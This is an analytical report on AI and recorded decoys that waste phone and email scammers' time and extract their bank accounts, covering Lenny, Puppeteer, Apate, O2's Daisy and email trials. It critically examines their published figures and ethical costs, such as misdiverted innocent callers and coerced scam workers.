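Sahin and colleagues transcribed 200 calls from a public YouTube channel. The callers stayed on the line for an average of 10 minutes and 13 seconds and heard an average of 27 of Lenny's turns, and 72% of the calls lasted long enough for the recordings to repeat. Callers said outright in only 11 calls that Lenny was a recording or an automated system. Seven callers thought he had dementia or tried to reach his nurse.

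The ten-minute average comes from calls that the server's owner chose to publish. Of all 19,402 calls the server logged over 18 months, 78% lasted less than two minutes. Many of those were failed transfers or calls that an automatic dialler placed and then dropped, so a short call does not mean that the caller recognised a bot. The 4,094 longer calls averaged 5.6 minutes and totalled about 385 hours. Vice's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll* quotes Lenny's operator as saying that only 1 to 2% of calls pass ten minutes.

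Only 59 of the 200 transcribed calls were scams; 127 were telemarketing and 14 were fundraising. The scam calls were significantly shorter than the others, and 89% of the scammers hung up without saying goodbye. Sahin and colleagues suggest that scammers leave once they realise Lenny will not do what they ask.

They estimated that an overseas call centre costs 15 to 20 cents a minute. At that rate, 385 hours cost the callers' employers between about $3,500 and $4,600 over 18 months, plus whatever the callers might have earned from other people in that time. Lenny had around 500 users, so a decoy of this kind would need far more of them to hurt the trade.

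### Why a fixed recording worked

Callers who read from a script mostly ask questions that can be answered with "yes", and Lenny's opening turns suit those questions. He gives his name, says he is having trouble hearing, says yes, says yes again with more enthusiasm, and then says yes and asks about something the caller supposedly mentioned. When he says he is having trouble hearing, callers tend to shorten their pitch to a single yes-or-no question, which the next recording answers. Depending on the question, they take the same "yes" as confirmation that Lenny owns the house or wants to hear the offer.

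Lenny's hesitations and restarts make him sound old, which gives callers a reason to forgive replies that don't fit the conversation. Later recordings are long stories about his family. Relieu (2024), in *How Lenny the bot convinces you that he is a person*, finds that these longer turns strengthen the impression of a real character. They also force the caller to wait for a gap and then find a way back to the script. He always seems interested in the offer, so the caller has a reason to try again.

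Lenny can waste a scammer's time, but as a recording it can't name a bank when the scammer asks or gather intelligence such as an account number.

Re:scam, launched in 2017 by the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe, did a similar job by email. People forwarded scam emails to the bot, which removed their personal details, took on a persona and kept replying until the scammer gave up, according to RNZ's *New chat bot designed to scam online scammers* (2017). Email suits a simple bot because people don't expect an instant reply.

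The Independent's *Email scammers targeted by new bot* reported that Netsafe's bot had so far sent 16,000 emails and wasted 25 days of scammers' time. When Netsafe brought the service back with newer AI, its *ReScam returns* (2024) put the first version's totals at more than a million emails and more than five years. Both counts work out at between two and three minutes per email, so Netsafe may have multiplied the number of emails by a fixed amount of time. If so, the time totals only reflect how many emails the bot sent, and it's unclear how long scammers spent reading them.

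### How a language-model decoy handles a call

A scammer's call can reach a decoy in several ways. *Scamming the scammers* (Molloy, 2023) describes how researchers at Macquarie University in Australia used number seeding for Apate, an early voice decoy, putting its phone numbers on web pages and into spam apps. A person who has answered a scam call can also transfer it to a decoy, but Sahin and colleagues found this clumsy on mobile phones, which give apps little control over calls. A phone company can also divert the call for the customer.

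Some decoys ring the scammers instead. Western Amber, built by the YouTuber Kitboga and his team, calls known scam centres, according to Fulcrum. These decoys have to get past the scammers' checks. Scam-baiters interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* said that some call centres ignore numbers from popular internet phone services. Others ask for the code shown in their fake pop-up, or ask for a postcode and hang up if it doesn't match the phone number. Scammers also change their own numbers often, sometimes within a day.

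The decoy then needs a consistent persona. Human scam-baiters keep a crib sheet for each character with an invented birthday, address and card number. *Anansi* (2026) describes a system for answering job scams by text that automatically generates a profile with demographic and financial details for each new conversation. The system stores the profile so that its answers still match if a second scammer takes over or the chat moves to another app. On the phone, the voice has to fit the persona too. One scam-baiter said that scammers have learned to distrust a common "old lady" voice changer.

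The decoy stalls by agreeing to every request without completing any. A scammer who is refused has reason to try someone else, but one who hears about a flat battery or a lost pair of glasses may still expect the money. Scam-baiters use elaborate versions of this tactic. When scammers send them to buy gift cards, some play the sounds of a car and a shop, and one also acts as the cashier. They also build fake banking websites with balances and past transfers, so a scammer watching the screen sees what looks like a real attempt to pay.

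Stalling also helps to hide how long the software takes to reply. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) estimate that their decoy design would need 1.5 to 6 seconds per reply for its three language-model steps. They consider this acceptable because human scam-baiting calls contain pauses of three to five seconds. But the slowest replies would be longer than those pauses, and converting speech to text and back would add more time. A decoy can fill the gap by asking the scammer to wait while it pretends to look for a pen.

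The easiest time for a decoy to ask for an account number is when the scammer demands a payment, because anyone making a transfer needs the recipient's details. The decoy can say the bank's form also requires a name, then read the digits back, which sounds natural and catches speech recognition errors. If it then says the payment failed, the scammer may offer another account. One scam-baiter claimed to have collected about 73 bank accounts from a single scammer.

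A decoy's attempts to stall a scammer and to get information from him can conflict. In an invented call, a man claiming to work for the bank tells "Margaret", a decoy with the persona of a 78-year-old widow, to move £4,000 to a safe account. Margaret says she must find her glasses, and then that someone is at the door. Each excuse takes a minute or two, but the man still hasn't read out an account number, and a third excuse may persuade him that she will never pay. If Margaret had asked "Which account number?" straight away, she would have sounded strangely eager for a frightened customer. A better reply is "I've got the page up, dear, but it won't let me go on without a name and a number." That gives him a reason to disclose the account, and Margaret can then spend several minutes pretending to mishear it. Once the decoy has the full number, it loses little if he hangs up.

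### Puppeteer: a language model with a dialogue plan

A language model handling this by itself may fail to ask, or ask so often that it gives itself away. In *Puppeteer*, Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both problems by adding a fixed dialogue plan to OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

Puppeteer first uses the model to classify each message from the scammer. The message might ask for information, offer help, raise a problem, refuse a request or do none of these, and the model gives each possibility a probability. A separate check looks for the information Puppeteer wants, such as a phone number. If it isn't there, Puppeteer updates its estimate of how the scammer is resisting:

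new weight = (1 − m) × old probability + m × probability from the latest message

Here m is the highest probability in the latest message, and the program rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The latest message therefore outweighs the history when it is clear, but changes little when it is ambiguous. In the paper's example, Puppeteer asks for a phone number and the scammer asks for the victim's number instead. The model classifies this as a request for information with a probability of 0.88, and the estimate for that kind of resistance rises from 0.19 to 0.67.

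The plan then determines the instruction for the next reply. Puppeteer alternates between asking and chatting, and asks at most twice in a row unless it is making progress. After 12 turns without progress, it offers an invented personal detail about itself to try to get information in return. If that fails too, it only chats, to use up the scammer's time.

Charnsethikul and colleagues tested Puppeteer on paid volunteers who played scammers in text conversations. The volunteers had to get a victim's card details, address and phone number, either by posing as Amazon customer service or by offering a gift card from an invented company. The decoy had to get the volunteer's address and phone number, which the researchers had made up. Each combination of scam and decoy had 22 conversations, each with a different volunteer.

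| Scam | Decoy | At least part of an address | Full address | Phone number | Volunteer thought it was human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Model alone | 12 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Amazon | Puppeteer | 15 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Gift card | Model alone | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Gift card | Puppeteer | 15 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Puppeteer got at least part of an address in 68% of conversations in each scam. The model alone did so in 55% of conversations in one scam and 36% in the other, although *Send to which account?* cites the model's rate as 50%. Across both scams, Puppeteer succeeded in 30 of 44 conversations and the model alone in 20 of 44, a difference with a p-value of about 0.05. Charnsethikul and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small.

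Puppeteer's advantage over the model alone disappears if only full addresses count, since each decoy got 15. They also got nearly the same number of phone numbers, 19 for Puppeteer and 18 for the model alone. The plan added only partial addresses, such as the name of a city. These may help investigators link scams, but a bank can't use part of an account number. The plan's clearer benefit may be that more volunteers took the decoy for a person.

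The volunteers also risked nothing by giving away an invented address, while a scammer who reveals a mule account may lose it. But a scammer who wants a bank transfer eventually has to name an account, and has no need to give the victim a home address. The 68% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a decoy would obtain a payment account, and could be too high or too low.

### Tests with a model on both sides

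Researchers can run far more conversations with simulated scammers than with volunteers. *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) paired four victim models with two scammer models, and each pair ran 100 dialogues for each of four phone scams, or 3,200 in total. The scammer had to extract personal information, while the victim had to make the dialogue last as long as possible and reveal as little as possible. The victim could use invented details as bait. Dialogues had at most 50 turns, and each reply had at most 30 words.

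OpenAI's GPT-4 did best at playing the victim, with the highest scores for naturalness and coherence, while DeepSeek's model was good at keeping the scammer engaged. But GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 3, including its own, and models may give higher scores to text that resembles what they would write. The researchers had people check a sample of GPT-4's judgements about content. Its judgements matched theirs on all the personal information and on 78% of the persuasion tactics.

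They then compared the dialogues with 338 transcripts, 179 hours in all, of YouTubers baiting real scammers. GPT-4's replies were about as long as the YouTubers', and its dialogues lasted about as many turns. It gave out financial details more often, in 30 to 60% of dialogues depending on the scam and the opponent, compared with 14 to 32% for the YouTubers. Most of the GPT-4 percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests that each is based on about ten dialogues rather than the full hundred.

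The comparison shows that a model can produce something that looks like a scam-baiting call. It doesn't show whether a real scammer would stay on the line, and the simulated scammers were poor substitutes for real ones. GPT-4 scored their naturalness between 1.23 and 2.29 out of 3, while the simulated victims scored at least 2.84. Safety training had also made the scammer models repetitive.

### A scammer who can hang up

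Unlike a simulated scammer, a real one gives up chances to make money from other victims while talking to a decoy. A real scammer can also leave at the first doubt. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* points out that a scammer who wrongly drops a real victim loses one possible payment, while one who trusts a decoy may lose a mule account. Puppeteer's volunteers could stop when a conversation became unproductive, but they had a reason to keep going because they received $3 only if the researchers judged their effort satisfactory.

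Even a small chance that the scammer hangs up after each of the decoy's replies adds up over a long call. Suppose that chance is 5%, and the scammer reveals an account only after the thirtieth reply. About 21% of calls would get that far. If the decoy obtained the account in 68% of those calls, it would succeed in about 15% of all calls, whereas its success rate would be 68% in a test where nobody hangs up.

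In *Game of Phones*, Basta and colleagues let the scammer hang up. They ran 100 dialogues with each of three models, with the same model playing both scammer and victim. Before every turn, each side chose one of ten tactics, guided by how well its choices had worked in up to 20 earlier games. The scammer earned 100 points for a full set of card details and 15 for hanging up early, and lost points as time passed. The victim's score was the negative of the scammer's.

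The scammer won 59% of the 300 games. The rate was 41% when DeepSeek's model played the decoy, 49% with GPT-4 and 88% with Mixtral. Scammers obtained full card details in only 11 to 24% of games, so most of their wins presumably came from hanging up. If so, they hung up in about 28% of the games with DeepSeek's model and 64% of those with Mixtral. DeepSeek's model did best by answering questions with questions, which it did in 70% of its turns.

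These rates depend on the 15-point reward for hanging up, which the researchers set so that a scammer who had learned little by the middle of a call would score higher by leaving. A real scammer's reward for hanging up depends on how quickly the next victim answers, which no simulation has measured. Basta and colleagues say that tests with human scammers are still needed. Lenny's log is cruder evidence, but its callers were free to leave, and most did within two minutes.

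### Legal and ethical limits

Sahin and colleagues note that many countries require both sides to consent to the recording of a call, and that recording without consent can count as illegal wiretapping. A decoy that asks permission would make the scammer suspicious, since people who answer the phone rarely ask. Its operator therefore has to run it where such recording is legal, or keep less of what it hears. Keeping less can mean losing evidence, because a bank or the police may want the recording to show that the scammer gave a particular account number.

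Entrapment is mainly a concern when the police run a decoy or direct someone who does. In US law, it means that the government induced a crime that the accused was not already inclined to commit. A decoy that waits for a scammer to call and demand money is unlikely to count as entrapment. The risk grows if the decoy makes the first contact and suggests a payment. A cautious design lets the other person bring up money first, which also protects callers who aren't scammers. Most of Lenny's callers were selling something or raising funds, and asking one of them for an account number could get an honest business reported to its bank.

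An invented persona can also harm a stranger if its details belong to a real person. One scam-baiter in *Beyond the Prank* checks that no real person is connected with the address he uses. Card numbers, photographs and voices need the same care, and Kitboga's team trained Western Amber on recordings from volunteers who had consented. Scammers keep lists of the numbers of people who talk to them and sell these to other call centres, so the next person given a decoy's old phone number could get scam calls for years.

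## Phone decoys on live networks

Phone companies in Britain, Australia, Russia and Estonia have put AI decoys on their networks. The people who call these decoys are trying to steal money and can hang up whenever they like, unlike the volunteers in an experiment. The companies advertise calls of up to 54 minutes, but the average call is far shorter. On the Australian network TPG, diverted callers stayed with a decoy for about 42 seconds on average.

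### O2's Daisy

The British phone company Virgin Media O2 introduced the decoy Daisy in November 2024 as a chatty grandmother who talks about her knitting and her kitten. *‘I’ve Got All the Time in the World’* (Shibu, 2024) describes Daisy as an ordinary voice agent that could invent personal details when scammers asked for them. Jim Browning, a YouTuber who exposes scammers, helped train Daisy.

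To attract calls, O2 used number seeding to get Daisy's number onto lists that scammers use to find victims (Wise, 2024, *A phone company developed an AI 'granny' to beat scammers*). O2 said that Daisy had kept some scammers talking for 40 minutes. By 10 December, Daisy had answered more than 1,000 calls. At 40 minutes each, 1,000 calls would total about 28 days, but the real total must be much lower. By comparison, a separate O2 system that labels suspicious calls flagged over 150 million in three months, or more than 1,000 a minute, according to GASA's *Fighting Back on Mobile Scams*.

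Daisy was also a publicity campaign. O2 launched it just before International Fraud Awareness Week, gave it the title "Head of Scammer Relations" and made a video with Amy Hart, a former reality-show contestant who had been scammed. Wise reports that O2 wanted to raise awareness as well as occupy scammers. In *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers’ time*, the software developer Simon Willison found it hard to tell from the press release whether this was a lasting project or a short-term marketing gimmick. Later call figures are hard to find, so it is unclear whether O2 kept Daisy running.

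The campaign may have helped people even if the calls achieved little, because a reminder that callers can lie about who they are might stop someone from paying a scammer. To measure that effect, O2 would have to compare people who saw the campaign with similar people who did not.

### Apate in Australia

Apate has published more figures than any other project. Its founder, Dali Kaafar, is a professor at Macquarie University in Sydney. He once kept a scam caller talking for about 40 minutes to amuse his children, then decided software should do the job. The early trials that Molloy described in 2023 led to the founding of the company in 2024. That August, Macquarie University (2024) announced a pilot with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank).

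Some calls reach Apate's decoys through number seeding, which uses dedicated numbers that phone companies supply. CommBank (2025) describes thousands of personas that differ in age, gender and tone and use Australian slang. The bank says it uses information the decoys collect to issue alerts and block scams in near real time, but it does not disclose its methods.

TPG Telecom, whose networks include Vodafone in Australia, began diverting some suspected scam calls to Apate in April 2025, according to Niesche (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*. In one call, a man claiming to be from the "Amazon fraud department" said the customer had been charged $999.98 for a laptop and needed to give card details to cancel the purchase. The decoy kept him talking for seven and a half minutes.

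By December 2025, TPG had diverted more than 435,000 calls. It had blocked 37 million outright that year, so diverted calls were only about 1% of those it stopped. The number of diverted calls had risen to nearly 590,000 by October 2026, according to Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*.

Amelia Limbrick, who manages fraud prevention at TPG, told Niesche that the company had started the project to waste scammers' time but found the information it collected more valuable than expected. Customers often forward scam texts, which gives TPG the exact wording. After a scam call, they may remember only part of the conversation or be too embarrassed to describe it, but a decoy can record an entire call.

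### Russia and Estonia

The Russian phone company Beeline launched a decoy called "Cybergrandmother" in 2025 and added "Cybergrandson" in June 2026 to protect teenagers. Beeline diverts about 500 calls a month to Cybergrandmother, according to www1.ru's *Beeline assigns "Cybergrandson" to teenagers* (2026). From January to June 2026, Cybergrandmother talked to scammers for about 70 hours, and the longest call lasted 30 minutes. Beeline plans to add more personas so that the decoy matches the age and gender of the customer the scammer called.

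A second Russian company, T2, wants to run phone decoys on a larger scale. On 1 December 2026, CNews' *Т2 запустит мощный ИИ, чтобы изводить телефонных мошенников* (2026) reported that T2 had asked software suppliers to propose a system that could hold at least 250 scammers on the line at once. T2's fraud detection would choose the calls by phone number, and the customer's phone would not ring. The company also wants to prevent the language model from giving scammers personal information or codes from text messages.

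Elisa, a phone company in Estonia, introduced a decoy in November 2026 to supplement its existing tools for detecting and blocking scam calls. The decoy is meant to make scam calls slower and more expensive until they become unprofitable, according to Telecompaper's *Elisa Estonia implements AI system designed to combat scammers*. Apate's decoys may also spread to more countries, because Mobileum, which sells analytics software to phone companies, now offers them to its customers.

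### How long callers stay

Dividing the total time by the number of conversations gives an average for each project.

| Project | Source of the figures | Conversations | Total time | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apate, all customers, to October 2026 | Apate | 2.5 million | 17 years | 3.6 minutes | – |
| Apate at TPG, to August 2025 | Apate, later GSMA | 280,000 | 100 days | 31 seconds | 54 minutes |
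| Apate at TPG, to December 2025 | TPG | 435,000 | 7 months | 42 seconds | – |
| Beeline, first five months of 2026 | Beeline | about 2,500 | 70 hours | 100 seconds | 30 minutes |

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in the result. Apate gave the 17-year figure to the news site TechCrunch, and 紫牛新闻's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that no outsider has fully audited Apate's numbers. The figures of 280,000 calls and 100 days appear in *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study from GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone companies. Kaafar had given the same numbers to Startup Daily two months earlier, so the case study probably repeats the company's count rather than independently confirming it.

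The 54-minute call lasted more than 100 times as long as the average call in the same pilot. One unusually patient scammer among 280,000 callers is enough to set such a record. In 2023, the trial decoys averaged five minutes a call and Kaafar's team was aiming for 40, according to Molloy.

Calls may have become longer as the project went on. Between August and December 2025, TPG's totals grew by about 155,000 calls and 113 days of call time, or roughly a minute per call. The totals are rounded, so the true average could be ten seconds higher or lower. The decoys may have improved, or TPG may have changed which calls it diverted.

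Lenny, the set of 16 recordings, had a longer average call than TPG's decoys. Its log of 19,402 calls included 385 hours in calls of two minutes or more, so the average was at least 71 seconds, even if all the other calls are counted as zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apate, because people transferred callers to Lenny by hand and many of those callers were telemarketers with a legitimate reason to persist. Still, the published averages provide no evidence that a language model holds callers longer than a recording does.

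An average can also be low even when a minority of calls are useful. If nine in ten callers hung up after 10 seconds and the rest stayed for five and a half minutes, the average would still be 42 seconds. As with Lenny, many of the short calls may not have had a person on the other end. The share of calls that last longer than one, five and 20 minutes would be a far better measure of how well a decoy works than the average or the record.

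At 42 to 63 seconds each, TPG's 590,000 calls would add up to about one of the 17 years. Apate's other 1.9 million conversations would then have taken 16 years, or about 4.4 minutes each. Lacsina notes that the decoys also answer messages and emails. If Apate counts a text chat from the first message to the last, the total includes time the scammer spent writing to other people.

### What a short call can reveal

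Even a thirty-second call may reveal which organisation the scammers are impersonating, because a scammer normally names a bank, a shop or a government agency straight away. GSMA reports that the TPG pilot identified more than 20,000 impersonated organisations, or about one for every 14 calls. That figure probably includes some organisations more than once, but a bank or shop that learns it is being impersonated can still warn its customers.

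Scammers reveal payment accounts much later, and some never need to. The "Amazon" caller wanted the customer's card details, which a scammer can use to take money without naming his own account.

According to 紫牛新闻, Apate says it has collected more than 250,000 pieces of intelligence, or one for every ten conversations. The total includes phone numbers, websites and the names of impersonated brands as well as payment accounts, so the ratio is not the rate at which scammers disclose accounts. Researchers have measured that rate for text and email decoys, but the phone companies' published totals do not separate accounts from other intelligence.

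### What 17 years amounts to

Apate's decoys have held 17 years of conversations in total, or about 149,000 hours. The romance-baiting division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues described had about 300 staff. If each of them worked 12 hours a day for 300 days a year, the division would work 1.08 million hours a year. The decoys' conversations would therefore have occupied it for about seven weeks.

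The cost to scammers is also small. Sahin and colleagues estimated a cost of 15 to 20 cents a minute for an overseas call centre, so 17 years of staff time would cost between $1.3 million and $1.8 million. Americans reported losing more than a thousand times as much to tech-support scams in 2025. Scammers also lose what they would have earned from other people in that time, which could exceed the wages.

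Decoys also cost money to run. ViKing, the automated caller from the 2024 experiment, cost almost $13 per hour of conversation, compared with $9 to $12 for the call centre. At those prices, defenders who only wanted to waste scammers' time would spend about as much as the scammers lost. Voice agents may have become cheaper since then. GSMA describes TPG's costs as low because Apate had already built the system.

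If TPG had sent all 37 million blocked calls to decoys and each had lasted 42 seconds, the decoys would have wasted about 430,000 hours of scammers' time, equivalent to a year's work by 120 full-time scammers. T2's planned 250 lines could in principle waste 2.2 million hours a year if all of them were busy around the clock. With calls of 42 seconds, that would take about 514,000 scam calls a day, which is more than TPG diverted in its first eight months. To keep the lines busy with fewer calls, T2 would need decoys that hold callers much longer.

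### How Apate estimates the money saved

GSMA reports that the TPG pilot prevented more than $7.6 million in losses, an estimate made using a method from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre. *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, a page from Australia's Economic Accelerator, a government programme that funded some of Apate's work, shows how such an estimate can be made. Kaafar says there that the decoys take up 600 hours of scammers' time a month and that the average scam loss is A$2,365. From this he estimates that they prevent more than A$1.7 million in losses a month.

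A$1.7 million is about 719 average losses, so the estimate is right only if scammers would have completed one scam in every 50 minutes they spent with a decoy. At the same rate, $7.6 million corresponds to about 112 days. That fits the "100+ days" in the pilot, so Apate probably calculated both estimates in a similar way.

That success rate is implausibly high. A scammer who took A$2,365 every 50 minutes would make about A$10 million in a year of 3,600 working hours. Two hundred such scammers would take A$2.03 billion, the total Australians reported losing to all scams in 2024, and far more than 200 people work in the trade. Kaafar told Molloy that only a small percentage of the thousands of calls scammers make each week succeed.

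Most of the time at TPG was spent on calls that averaged about half a minute, and a scammer who hangs up that early loses little more than the time it takes to try another number. The estimate might be closer to the truth if every decoy conversation replaced one with a victim who was already close to paying.

Niesche reports that TPG already blocked scam calls and now diverts some of them instead. A blocked call can't lead to a loss either, so diversion should be compared with blocking. Diversion adds only the extra time the scammer spends on the line and the information the decoy collects. It prevents a loss when the scammer would have used that time to reach a victim on another number or network, or when a bank uses the information to stop a payment.

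### One bank's 76% fall in scam losses

Some articles about Apate mention that CommBank's customers now lose 76% less to scams. The figure compares losses in January to June 2025 with their peak in July to December 2022. It comes from CommBank (2025), an announcement that doesn't mention Apate.

Most of the fall came before the pilot with Apate. Losses dropped by 37% in the six months after the peak, according to Retail Banker International's *Australian consumers more scam aware as losses fall*. They then halved in the year to June 2024 compared with the year before, as CommBank's *CBA cuts scam losses for customers* (2024) reports. If losses in the peak half-year are set at 100, these figures imply the following course:

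| Period | Losses per half-year | Apate's work with the bank |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | 100 | None |
| January to June 2023 | 63 | None |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 41 on average | None |
| January to June 2025 | 24 | Pilot announced in August 2024 |

Losses had therefore already fallen by about 59% before the pilot began. Apate could have contributed only to the later drop from about 41 to 24, when other measures were also in use. CommBank spent more than A$450 million on preventing fraud, scams and other financial crime in the second half of 2024. One of its tools, NameCheck, checks the name on an account before a customer pays. The bank estimates that it prevented more than A$40 million in scam payments in the year to June 2024.

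Another large Australian bank, ANZ (2025), reports that its customers' scam losses fell by 49% between October 2023 and June 2024 compared with the same months a year earlier, and by another 15% a year later. ANZ credits its own new tools and customer education. Nationally, losses fell by 25.9% in 2024. These declines make it more likely that measures across the country explain much of CommBank's improvement.

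In *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 张 also points out that the 76% can't be attributed to Apate alone. CommBank could provide better evidence by counting the payments it stopped because a decoy had supplied an account the bank didn't already know about.

### Innocent callers

When a phone company diverts a call by mistake, a legitimate caller ends up talking to a machine that pretends to be the customer. GSMA reports that the TPG pilot had a "scam traffic detection accuracy" of 98%. The number of legitimate callers diverted depends on what that percentage measures and how common scam calls are.

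Suppose a network carries a million calls, of which 10,000 (1%) are scams, and its detector correctly classifies 98% of scam calls and 98% of innocent ones. It would divert 9,800 scam calls to decoys, along with 19,800 of the 990,000 innocent calls. About two thirds of the people talking to decoys would then be innocent. A detector that never diverted anybody would be more accurate, at 99%, because 99% of the calls are innocent.

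The result is much better if the company uses the detector only on calls that already look suspicious. If half of 10,000 such calls are scams, the same detector would divert 4,900 scam calls and 100 innocent ones. The 98% could also mean that 98% of the diverted calls were scams, in which case about 5,600 of the 280,000 calls diverted in TPG's pilot came from innocent people.

GSMA says TPG restores wrongly diverted calls in under 20 seconds. That limits the harm, but 20 seconds is long enough for a clinic to mention an appointment to a decoy it mistakes for the patient. Callers may also hang up, thinking they have the wrong number. Unless the phone company checks the recording, it may count them as scammers who gave up.

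Blocking can affect innocent callers. Scammers often spoof other people's numbers, so a phone company that blocks or diverts calls from a number may stop its real owner from getting through. TPG acknowledges this in a notice that 1Stream's *telstra spam protect* passes on. Since March 2025, callers from blocked numbers have heard a recording that tells them to contact their provider and quote a code. A diverted caller instead hears a decoy designed to sound like a customer, so the mistake is harder to notice. Beeline's plan to match the decoy to the customer's age and gender would make it even harder.

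Seeded numbers largely avoid the problem, because friends, clinics and banks have no reason to call them. A phone company that relies on seeding must wait for scammers to find its numbers, but it does not put its customers' calls at risk.

### Coerced workers

Some scam workers are trafficking victims whose bosses use violence to keep output up. If a decoy wastes an hour of such a worker's time, the bosses may punish the worker.

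The way companies present their decoys makes this worse. O2's video used scammers' angry outbursts as comedy. In Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers*, Kaafar says his team celebrated the first time a scammer swore at one of its decoys, and that the company's dashboard has a milestone for the ten millionth swear word. The person swearing may be a willing criminal or someone afraid of being punished at the end of the shift.

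Defenders of decoys can reply that the worker would otherwise spend that hour on a real victim, who might lose their savings. This is a good reason to answer the call, but it does not justify taunting the caller or publishing the recording as entertainment.

Many phone scammers are also not captives. For example, the callers in the Ukrainian network worked for commission, while the best evidence of forced labour comes from compounds where most of the work is chat. The objection therefore probably applies more to text decoys, which can take up weeks of an operator's effort, than to phone decoys. But a phone company usually can't tell whether a caller is a captive.

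The short average call also limits the harm for now. A worker who loses 42 seconds to a decoy loses about as much time as in any other unsuccessful call. The objection becomes more serious as phone decoys get better at keeping callers on the line.

Decoys could also reduce the demand for trafficked workers by making scams unprofitable, but they would have to receive a large share of scammers' calls, and they now receive far less than that. Until then, bosses who lose income to decoys might raise quotas or lengthen shifts.

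A decoy that collects information is easier to defend than one that only wastes time, because it can end the call once it has the account details. It could also listen for signs that the caller is being held captive and pass them to an anti-trafficking organisation, although a false alarm or a careless intervention might put the caller in danger. Interviews with people who have left the compounds could show whether bosses punish workers for time lost to decoys, and whether they treat these calls differently from other failed conversations.

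## Text and email decoys against real scammers

Researchers have published far more results on text decoys than on voice decoys, partly because emails and chats leave a complete transcript. They have also counted how often scammers give an account to send money to, a figure the phone companies don't publish. In the largest email trial, about one in six of the scammers the decoys wrote to gave them an account. There is much less evidence on whether banks then closed those accounts.

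### The first email trials

Netsafe's Re:scam bot sent replies that people had written in advance. Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022), in *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, compared such templates with two text generators built on an early language model. Their mail server collected scam emails from public reporting sites and randomly assigned each sender to one of the three methods. Over a month, 15% of the server's emails got a response, and only 42% of the conversations that followed were mainly with a person. The templates got more responses, but the generated emails kept conversations going for longer. In a second test, two copies of the server wrote to the same 92 scammers over 12 days. A quarter of the scammers answered, and 29% of those corresponded with both decoys at once.

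Bajaj and Edwards (2023), in *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, repeated the experiment with a newer model. They wrote to 819 scammers using three kinds of decoy. One was ChatGPT with instructions on how to behave, another was ChatGPT with sample emails by human scam-baiters, and the third used the templates from the 2022 study. 254 scammers answered, excluding probable automatic replies. ChatGPT with instructions alone received an average of 5.4 replies per conversation, compared with 3.6 for ChatGPT with the samples and 3.8 for the templates.

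Part of the improvement since 2022 did not come from ChatGPT, because the unchanged templates also started conversations with more scammers, 27% compared with 7% before. Bajaj and Edwards suggest that scammers may be more active in some seasons.

The ChatGPT decoys had access to only the latest email, so they often asked for things the scammer had already told them. This annoyed scammers but kept many of them writing. The same limit exposed one decoy when a suspicious scammer asked it to resend its first email and it couldn't. Other decoys accused the scammer of fraud, or said they had no WhatsApp account because they were an AI language model, which one scammer insisted did not exist.

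Both studies measured how long scammers stayed in touch. For the best ChatGPT decoy, the average time between a scammer's first and last reply was 2.8 days, but scammers were free to do other things for most of that time. If each email took five minutes to write, the average of 5.4 replies would take a scammer less than half an hour.

### A five-month deployment aimed at bank accounts

Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, in *Send to which account?*, evaluated a system designed to obtain account details from scammers. It used ChatGPT to write to 2,638 email addresses used by scammers, which the company running the system had collected from spam traps and scam-baiting platforms. The decoys used ten invented identities and exchanged 18,797 messages with the scammers over five months.

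According to Siadati and colleagues, 1,285 scammers (48.7%) answered, and about half of the addresses that did not reply no longer worked. The disclosure rate was 32% among answered conversations and 17.7% (466 of 2,638) across all approaches.

These figures are not quite consistent. Multiplying 48.7% by 32% gives a disclosure rate of about 15% over all approaches. The 32% implies 1,468 answered conversations, but 466 disclosures in 1,285 conversations would be 36%. The paper also reports 509 disclosures in 1,599 conversations in one place and only 33 disclosures in another. Excluding the 33, which is far below the other counts, the disclosure rate is between 15% and 19% of all approaches. If half of the silent addresses were dead, the decoys obtained an account from about 23% of the scammers they could reach.

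Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days of the first email, and 90% within 19 days. The median disclosure came eight turns into the conversation. Answered conversations had a median of nine messages and lasted a median of 4.4 days, but the longest lasted 139 days. Scammers rarely returned after a long silence, and Siadati and colleagues calculate that an operator can close a conversation after 28 days without an answer and be right 95% of the time.

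Successful conversations averaged 23 messages and unsuccessful ones 7. Siadati and colleagues conclude that persistence is a key driver of success. But part of the extra length could be a result of the disclosure, since a scammer who has named an account but not received the money has a reason to keep writing.

A person reviewed every message before it was sent. The decoys sent 9,477 messages and obtained 466 disclosures, so reviewers approved about 20 messages for each conversation in which a scammer disclosed an account. Reviewers sent the model's drafts unchanged for 120 days and could edit them for another 34 days. The table compares the two periods. Its disclosure counts and last row of percentages are calculated from the published figures.

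| | Drafts sent unchanged | Drafts open to editing |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers approached | 1,865 | 773 |
| Disclosures | 332 | 134 |
| Share of all approaches | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| Share of answered conversations, as reported | 30.9% | 34.0% |
| The same, using the paper's other count of answers | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| Average time to disclosure | 8.9 days | 3.8 days |
| Time by which 90% of disclosures had come | 25.3 days | 7.5 days |

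Siadati and colleagues say that human editing slightly improved the chance of a disclosure. But the periods with and without editing had almost the same disclosure rate when all approaches to scammers are counted. Among answered conversations, either period could have the higher rate, depending on which count is right.

The evidence that editing produced faster disclosures is also weaker than the averages suggest. A 34-day period leaves less time for slow disclosures to appear, which lowers the average. The median, which depends less on slow cases, was 3.2 days with editing and 3.3 days for the whole deployment. The company also changed its instructions to the model during the deployment and did not assign scammers to the two methods at random.

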